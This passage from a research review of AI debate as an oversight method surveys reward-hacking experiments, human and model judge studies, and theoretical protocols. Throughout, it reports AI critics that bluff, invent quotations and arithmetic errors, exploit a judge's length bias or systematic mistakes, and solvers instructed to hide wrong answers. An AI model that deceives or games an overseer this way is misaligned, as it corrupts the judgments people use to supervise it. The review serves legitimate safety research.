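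This is better evidence that replies help than the QuALITY experiments provided, but the replies were not very informative. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a reply to read. This may be because the weakened judge accepted the critic's bluffs too readily, and a denial from the solver was enough to make it check the solution again.

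### Debaters told to mislead

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. The researchers think solving a problem was an easier way to convince the judge than constructing a believable error.

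The solver recovered in this way with or without a critic, so the result is better evidence about reinforcement learning than about debate. Debate still reached a higher peak and had a more reliable judge. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave deception learned in training to future work.

They also instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop this critic from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Apparently, a solver can learn to answer correctly from a judge that a dishonest critic often fools, at least up to a point.

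### When the critic wins by length

All the debates described so far limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. In preliminary experiments without this penalty, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless researchers restrict them.

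This seriously qualifies the paper's title. Adding a critic reduced hacking by the solver, but the critic also had an incentive to hack the judge, and without a word limit its hacking was a worse problem than the solver's had been. If the critic always wins, the solver gets no reward for either right or wrong answers, so training doesn't favor right ones.

Khan and colleagues had limited their debaters' words for the same reason, but here a limit did not fully solve the problem. With a 150-word limit, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

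The limit also did not make the critic honest. Its default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden these instructions. Instructions to present the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

In their post about the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say that a lying critic is acceptable, comparing it to a defence lawyer who makes the best case regardless of guilt. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response, so the critic's claims would never reach users. The argument is reasonable as long as real mistakes remain easier to attack than correct solutions. The researchers admit that the critic fell short of the ideal lawyer, since many of its attempts to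 sway the judge were superficial, such as writing in capitals or demanding a verdict because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

The word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, and these are the mistakes a weak judge is most likely to need help with. Choosing a limit could be difficult on questions without an answer key. Developers would notice a critic that won almost every time, but they might not notice one that made the judge reject a few too many correct solutions.

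Part of the difficulty seems to be that the truth was not especially persuasive to this judge. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first assessment.

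### Critics that objected to everything

The forum study used the same basic game with smaller models. Qwen3-30B was both solver and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition questions. The critic had one turn in the shorter version. In the longer version, the solver could reply to the critique before the critic took a final turn.

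The solver became more accurate on new problems in every version. With Llama as the judge, debate did better than a baseline with no critic and worse than training on the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the versions' results were hard to distinguish, probably because that judge was almost perfect from the start. The researchers ran each version only once, and they acknowledge that they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline's.

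Llama's verdicts became much worse. In the longer debates, their agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because Llama rejected more correct solutions. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators had made the opposite mistake, accepting more wrong answers. In transcripts, the critic harshly condemned solutions as incomplete or inadequate, whatever their quality. It also learned to say in its first turn that a solution appeared correct and then attack it in its last, when the solver could no longer respond. The stronger judge showed the same tendency, but more gradually.

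The solver can improve in these conditions because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. For example, a judge might at first accept 95% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones, then only 30% and 10% after the critic learns to bluff. A correct solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the solver has the same incentive to be right. But if 90% of its solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 36%.

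This may be tolerable if developers only want the solver. It would be a problem if they also used the judge to decide which answers to trust, or if the critic became so effective that the 20-point difference disappeared, as probably happened in DeepMind's experiments without word limits.

### Why the two studies disagree

The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to the task. MATH was too easy for Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems and recognise most correct solutions. They think this led the other group to weaken the solver by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's model had no such limit on its private reasoning and still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

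An easy task could well encourage bad criticism. The critic's reward is higher when the judge rejects a solution, so if nearly all solutions are correct, the critic must attack correct work to score well. In DeepMind's debates, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at peak accuracy, so an honest critic had more real mistakes to find.

Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by training the same models on both sets of problems. DeepMind's own preliminary experiments suggest it is incomplete. The critic also came to dominate in those experiments, on harder problems and with unrestricted reasoning, until the researchers limited its word count. In the forum study, the limit of 768 tokens per piece of writing allowed critiques of roughly 500 words, several times as long as DeepMind's longest. DeepMind's shorter critiques could therefore account for much of the difference.

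The order of turns may matter too. The worst hacking in the forum study occurred when the critic spoke twice and had the last word, whereas DeepMind's longer debates ended with the solver. The forum researchers blame the hacking on both giving the critic the last word and not rewarding honest criticism. They suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, but they had not yet tried either.

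The judge's behavior may also matter, since debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* only when the judge checked the critic's claims. DeepMind's standard judge generally worked through both the solution and the critique, while forceful wording swayed Llama.

Guan and Hou also ran into difficulty with a related method, prover–estimator debate, which has theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, they used reinforcement learning to train models for this kind of debate on tasks that require reasoning over long texts. The theory assumes that each player learns a nearly optimal response to the other and that the training signal accurately reflects the intended rewards. Guan and Hou found that these assumptions did not hold in practice, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

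*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits the DeepMind paper with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but describes keeping debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject, because a judge can rework a doubtful step and every problem has one correct answer. The DeepMind researchers expect sound arguments to be much harder to tell from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions. Those questions have no answer key, so the researchers propose measuring success with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training.

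## Debates about disputed facts before people who already hold a view

Someone listening to an argument about vaccines usually can't check the evidence the way a judge of a mathematics debate can rework a doubtful step. The listener also probably had an opinion before the argument started, while judges of the debates about short stories began with almost no idea which answer was right. Arguments about vaccines also differ from the political conversations with a single chatbot, which had no right answer.

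Two teams have tested debate on factual questions with judges who already leaned one way, and one of them has also tested it on moral questions. Neither team trained its debaters to be persuasive or selected their most persuasive arguments. The results therefore show how an opposing debater affects judges with prior beliefs, but not how optimising the debaters for persuasion would affect them.

### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

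In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that other researchers had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 Americans chosen from 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

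Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could ask questions. The speakers could cite web pages from a pool that included misinformation, but judges could not read the pages. Some model judges were told to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address, which is a much weaker test than matching a quotation word for word.

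| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The abstract's figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics slightly more accurate. That difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

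The comparison of the two protocols also has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and possibly better at weighing arguments. Before the debates, they were only about 2 points more accurate than judges had been before the consultancies, so they probably didn't know much more about the claims.

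### Keeping right answers

Mainstream judges did better after debate than after consultancy entirely because they abandoned correct answers less often. The published figures imply that those who began with the right answer abandoned it 13% of the time after debate and 36% after consultancy. Those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one at nearly the same rate, 43% after debate and 42% after consultancy.

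Rahman and colleagues found much the same when they grouped all the judges by initial confidence. At every level of confidence, debate led fewer people to give up a right answer. The differences in how often people corrected a wrong answer could be due to chance.

In consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. When the consultant disagreed with a judge, the judge adopted the consultant's answer about 60% of the time. Judges therefore seem to have been too easy to persuade, although the researchers suggest that such disagreement often provoked resistance.

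Confidence followed a similar pattern. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

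### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge as that person. These judges were right after 77.3% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without these personal details.

When the debaters knew the judge's identity and could tailor their arguments to it, accuracy was 78.5%, barely different from when they could not. This was the closest the experiment came to making debaters more persuasive, but the researchers only told the debaters to use the information and did not measure whether it helped them win.

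Giving GPT-4o the human judges' personas did not make it a good substitute for them. After debates, the model and the matching person agreed on 66% of claims, compared with about 61% expected for two judges with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers from its training, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how debate helps a judge who doesn't know them.

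### Little-known technologies

Most people had heard arguments about COVID-19 for years. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, reports experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. The researchers recruited 507 human judges, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

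For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. One general question was whether people had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. A specific question under it was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and gave up. About half the judges began with the wrong general belief.

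Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote three turns of up to 100 words each. Each debater had to argue from its side's general statement, so the one defending the false answer had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. In the published debate on this question, one side cites Concorde, the British-French airliner, and the other replies that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Judges had agreed not to look anything up.

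The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. At least one official answer, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable because it depends on what counts as an organ.

| What people read | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
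| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Of the 23 people in that group who changed their answers, 19 switched to the right one. But the group happened to start well below chance, which left more room for improvement. Its final accuracy was only 9 percentage points above that of the consultancy group, a difference that could be due to random variation.

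A gain of about 10 points is more realistic than 16. The people in the last two rows also read a debate and answered the same question before and after it. Their discussion came after the second answer, so they can be combined with the headline group. Accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This smaller gain is still good evidence that reading a debate helped.

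In the headline group, accuracy rose most among people who started with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though most of them still chose the wrong answer. Among those who started with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate corrected mistakes here, unlike in the comparison with consultancy among mainstream COVID-19 judges. People may give up a belief more readily if they formed it only a few minutes earlier.

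The consultancy group gained more confidence than the debate group despite becoming no more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

### A different question on the same topic

To test whether a debate did more than tell people which of two sentences to choose, the researchers asked some people afterward about a different part of the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A person who now believed that supersonic airliners had existed should find the commercial flight more plausible.

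These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question they had just read about. The benefit may have carried over, as the researchers infer, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the true accuracy of the group that answered the original question could be as much as 13 points higher.

The debaters' instructions also made transfer easier. They required each side to argue from its general statement, so every debate on supersonic flight was partly about whether such aircraft existed. Readers might have learned less about the accident from a debate confined to the details of American policy.

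### Model judges that already knew the answers

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight language models as judges. Most of the models could answer many of the questions correctly without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
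| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. A judge that would answer correctly without a debate has little accuracy to gain from one and can still be persuaded to choose the wrong side. Some small models also strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

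The researchers created judges with wrong beliefs by telling the models what to believe about each topic, and told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it was given, so its accuracy when given the wrong belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes abandoned the wrong belief, and its accuracy when given one rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

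These differences may reflect how each model balanced two conflicting instructions more than how well it weighed the arguments. The paper's title is also too sweeping. Two models besides GPT-5.2 improved significantly when half the judges had received the right belief and half the wrong one. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%.

### Voting and discussing

Combining several judges' answers might cancel out individual mistakes. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

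These gains of 19 points look much larger than the gain for individuals, but part of the difference is arithmetic. If three people make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

After a debate, the 324 people were right 58.6% of the time. If three people with that accuracy voted independently, the majority would be right 62.8% of the time, very close to the observed figure. When individual accuracy is below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single person, so voting exaggerates any change that takes individuals from just below 50% to above it. Voting is still useful as long as the debate has already made most judges right.

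Discussion helped less than voting. Among people who discussed the question with one another, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by 5 points. When two language models joined the discussion, people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

### When the minority is right

With panels of models as judges, the researchers could control each judge's starting belief. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the judges given one belief outnumbered those given the other by one. Diverse panels mixed five models, and each judge had a different demographic identity. After reading a debate and answering, the judges discussed it for three rounds and answered again.

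Judges tended to join the majority. In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones did.

| Panel | Minority judges who abandoned a right answer | Minority judges who abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels. This would be a problem for debate, which relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. But the evidence is weak, since the difference in uniform three-judge panels was not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that copies of Claude may simply have followed an instruction to believe something false more firmly.

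The contrast between uniform and diverse panels is stronger, at least with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered that of uniform ones. Diversity may not be the reason, because the diverse panels were already more accurate before the debate and included models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that gave up false beliefs more readily.

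Forcing uniform three-judge panels to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because about 4% of panels failed to agree and the researchers counted those as wrong.

### Questions with no correct answer

The same team had earlier tried debate on questions where nobody can measure the judge's accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, including whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

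Models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, which may be because sincere arguments are better or because the judge shared those views. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku strongly tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing, with an average agreement of 84.5% over 24 verdicts on each question. If models from different companies have similar moral opinions, a debater that defends its own opinion is often defending the judge's too.

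This explanation also fits what happened when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed. It rated arguments written against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the winning side did not win by writing arguments that another model considered better. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a false position takes more effort and therefore leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people.

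The researchers also described to the models a judge who would disagree with them, then let them choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, though they rarely changed sides without the description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. A lone speaker rewarded for approval could therefore succeed by telling people what they already think. Assigning the sides in a debate prevents this, because one debater always has to argue against the judge's view.

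### What a better verdict could mean

Without a correct answer, judge accuracy is undefined, so a debate has to improve something else. One possibility is balance, where the verdict doesn't depend on irrelevant features such as who spoke last. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. Having both write at once removes the advantage of replying last. But balance isn't enough, because a judge who always voted for their existing opinion would be perfectly consistent.

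Calibration is harder to define for moral questions than for factual ones. The COVID-19 experiment could detect overconfidence because it had an answer key, but the same overconfidence about a moral question would go unnoticed. Researchers could instead ask people how likely they are to keep their opinion after hearing another debate, then check whether they do.

A debate might also bring people closer to the view they would hold after hearing the best case for each side and taking time to reflect. This is probably the nearest equivalent to accuracy, but measuring it would require following people over time, and only a model judged the moral debates. A persuasive debater could also influence what people conclude on reflection, so people might still endorse a verdict months later only because the persuasion had lasted.

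## Formal models of when rival persuaders reveal the truth

Economists studied what self-interested speakers reveal to a listener long before language models were trained to debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered speakers who know all the relevant facts and can withhold them but can't lie about them. If the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener makes the same decision as someone who knows all the facts.

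To prove this, suppose the listener is about to make a wrong decision. Because the speakers' interests are opposed, at least one of them prefers the right decision and can bring it about by disclosing all the facts. The wrong decision therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which no speaker gains by changing only its own behaviour. The listener doesn't have to be suspicious or know what the speakers want, as long as it draws the right conclusion from the facts it sees.

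### A dispute over four documents

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and four documents bear on it. A letter counts 3 points for A, and a receipt counts 1. A photograph counts 4 points for B, and a diary counts 2. So B is right, by 6 points to 4. One debater argues for each answer, and the judge adds up the points they show it.

If B's debater shows only the diary, A wins by 4 points to 2, so B's debater gains by adding the photograph. A's debater then has nothing left to add. The judge reaches the right answer even though neither debater was rewarded for accuracy.

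A small change to the example shows how accuracy could rise as debaters become more persuasive. Each debater now has to search for its two documents and finds each with the same probability. The judge tosses a coin if the points are equal. The last column is for a lone speaker who defends A or B at random, with a judge who believes whatever evidence it sees.

| Chance of finding each document | Judge accuracy with two debaters | Judge accuracy with one speaker |
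|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Searching better for evidence makes every speaker more convincing, but it makes the judge more accurate only in debate, where the side with more evidence has more to find. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, except that their judges became less accurate when they heard from a consultant, whereas here accuracy stays the same.

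### Forgery, silence and shared interests

The result depends on all of its assumptions, including that debaters cannot forge evidence. If A's debater can forge a document worth 3 points, A wins by 7 to 6. If B's debater can forge one too, the better forger wins. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin flip: debating whether it came up heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. On QuALITY, verified quotes largely satisfy this assumption but the prose around them does not, which fits the finding that judges did worst when speakers could only argue in their own words.

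In theory, a judge can do better with one speaker than the table suggests. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a suspicious listener can reach the right decision without hearing from a rival. Suppose A's speaker shows the letter and the receipt to a judge who knows that four documents exist. The judge can assume that the missing two are as bad for A as possible and choose B, because the speaker would have shown them if they were harmless.

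That reasoning requires the judge to know what evidence exists and the speaker to be able to show all of it. Consultancy on QuALITY meets neither condition. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Even an honest consultant can't prove it is hiding nothing, because it can't quote the whole story.

Rivals who want the same thing are no better than one speaker. If both debaters gain when the judge chooses A, neither will produce the photograph. El and Zou's competing sellers were in this position because they promoted the same product.

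A limit on how much each side can show can also make the wrong side win. If A has one document worth 5 points and B has three worth 2 each, B is right by 6 to 5. But if each side can show only one document, A wins by 5 to 2. Every debate experiment limits length in some way, which puts answers that rest on many small pieces of evidence at a disadvantage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a mathematical model in which debaters can have reasons to confuse the judge or stall even when they can reveal only true facts.

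### When more speakers reveal less

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied speakers who decide what information to produce, such as which tests to run, before anyone knows the results. They showed that competing speakers reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever they want, if each can alone raise the available information to any higher feasible level, no matter what the others do. Without that condition, some combinations of interests lead competitors to reveal less than they would if they colluded.

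In one example, a machine fails if its two parts are of different types, and each part is equally likely to be either type. Testing only one part gives no information about whether they match. A company able to test both would do so if buyers rewarded it for the answer. If two companies can test only one part each, neither gains from testing alone, so both may stay silent even though both would profit from an answer.

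Debaters who have read the same story come close to meeting the condition, because each can quote any line the other left out, within its word limit. But the guarantee is weak when the speakers' interests coincide. Two sellers who both benefit from hiding a defect would reveal nothing if they colluded, so the guarantee still holds if they compete and reveal nothing.

### What optimal play proves

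These economic models assume that the listener can interpret the evidence once it is disclosed. Debate is meant for problems where the evidence may be too long or difficult for the judge. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They describe whether this is true as an empirical question, and support the claim with a proof about an idealised game.

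The proof replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. On its own, this algorithm can answer only fairly easy questions. With one speaker, it can also answer questions if the speaker can give it a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

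For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges her count of three. Alice must then divide the three between the two halves of that range, and Bob again picks a half where her count is wrong. After four divisions, they disagree about a single number, perhaps 15. The judge checks whether 15 is prime, and Alice loses because it isn't.

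With 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes only n divisions, and the judge never has to count the primes. If Alice's original total is correct, she can answer every challenge truthfully. If it is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong at each step, so Bob can always win by choosing a half with a wrong count.

The theorem shows that an honest debater wins under perfect play with a suitable judge, but not that training will produce perfect play or that people are good enough judges. In the experiments, the debaters are imperfect and the judges sometimes misread simple arguments. The original proposal also let both debaters choose their answers, even the same one, whereas in the QuALITY experiments one debater must defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues approved of assigning sides as a test, because if an honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty must be the best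 strategy.

### An experiment with pixels

Their own experiment came closer to the theory. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that could not see the rest. One program was honest and the other had to commit to a false label. Neither could lie about a pixel, and both searched for the best moves with full access to the judge.

The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of digits, where a win meant being able to defeat all nine possible lies. If the liar could change its label during the game, the honest side won on 74.4%.

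The experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with a single speaker, or consultant. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up, added that comparison. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell as consultants became more capable but stayed level in debate. However, debate was only slightly more accurate than averaging the judge's answers over several random sets of pixels. The follow-up concludes that the opponent helped mainly by limiting reward hacking, not in the way the complexity proof describes.

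When the researchers trained the judges to respond to the speakers they faced, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. Milgrom and Roberts's theory predicts something similar, since a judge who has learned what a speaker tends to hide has less need for a rival speaker. Real judges rarely get that training because it requires knowing the right answers.

### Flaws that neither side can find

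In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains an error. If he has to guess, his chance of choosing correctly can be as low as one in two at each division. With about a million numbers there are 20 divisions, so his chance of reaching the error can be as low as one in a million.

Beth Barnes (2020) described the general difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw. The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain an error, because that would also rule out many correct ones. This makes lying easier than refuting the lie, even when both debaters are equally capable.

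The QuALITY experiments largely avoid this problem. The debaters can search the whole story for a decisive line, and no argument is longer than a few hundred words. So these experiments can't show whether debate would still work when arguments are too complicated for either side to check. The mathematics experiments are a closer test, but the judge could have solved many of the problems alone.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses far more. These protocols work for a more limited class of problems, which the same researchers extended in 2025 with prover–estimator debate.

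### Estimating instead of locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge these estimates, and the debate continues on a smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to say where the flaw in the prover's argument is. If the prover doesn't know either, it can't tell which estimate to challenge.

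If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, an estimator that can't find the flaw might give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying the false step. But the estimator might give the same estimates for an argument with no flaw, and the honest prover would have to defend itself by disputing differences of one percentage point.

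The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates are slightly off. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate stability in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim but it is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single miscounted paper could overturn the conclusion, and his chance may be as low as one in 50.

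Many of the tasks in the experiments are unstable in this sense. One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical solution, and a single line of a story can refute an answer. Debate can still work in these cases if the critic can find that step or line, but the prover–estimator guarantee doesn't apply.

Adding more evidence may not make an argument stable either. One way to make it stable is to support each claim with independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online post, argues that a prover could supply evidence that looks independent but isn't, such as ninety-nine papers that could all be wrong because they use the same faulty dataset. Its author doesn't work on debate and says no specialist has checked the argument. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't verify independence,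 and list this as an open problem.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. Guan and Hou had trouble training such debaters, which suggests that this is a practical difficulty as well as a mathematical one.

### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

Li and colleagues handle the same class of stable problems with a simpler game. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks one at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and Alice has to divide that one. After d divisions, a person judges the claim that remains. Let ρ be the maximum sensitivity the rules allow, which is 4 in the example of the 66 papers. If Alice's original answer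 is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever her strategy. With three divisions, that is one in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch her with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000 claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, and Bob has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is false.

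They also prove that no protocol can do much better on such a question if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. None of the experiments described earlier tested this game. Most did not repeatedly divide claims, and none made a debater lose for relying on a fragile argument.

The proof also treats the judge's verdict on the final claim as correct by definition. One loss in 190 repetitions is enough to reject Alice's answer, so if the judge made independent mistakes on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice's answer would be rejected about 85% of the time. The judge would then have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose, which would take many more repetitions.

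### Judges with predictable errors

Predictable mistakes are worse, because a debater can aim for them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win. A judge might be right about 99% of simple claims, yet a debater that can choose how to divide an argument could steer the debate towards the other 1%. The result then depends on how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, and average accuracy may be a poor guide to that. A jury with varied members might help, but if most jurors share an error, a majority vote preserves it and adding jurors doesn't remove it. The experiments mostly measure average accuracy on fixed questions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics came closer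 to a worst-case test, and the critics in it learned to exploit the judge.

The UK's AI Security Institute also considers systematic human error a weakness of debate. Its post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes protocol changes that would only partly reduce the problem.

A correct refutation doesn't help if the judge can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on formal logic in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Logical errors by the judge caused 11 of these failures, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. They also read 12 failed debates about common misconceptions and found that six of the questions were ambiguous, so the assumption that each question has one correct answer was doubtful too.

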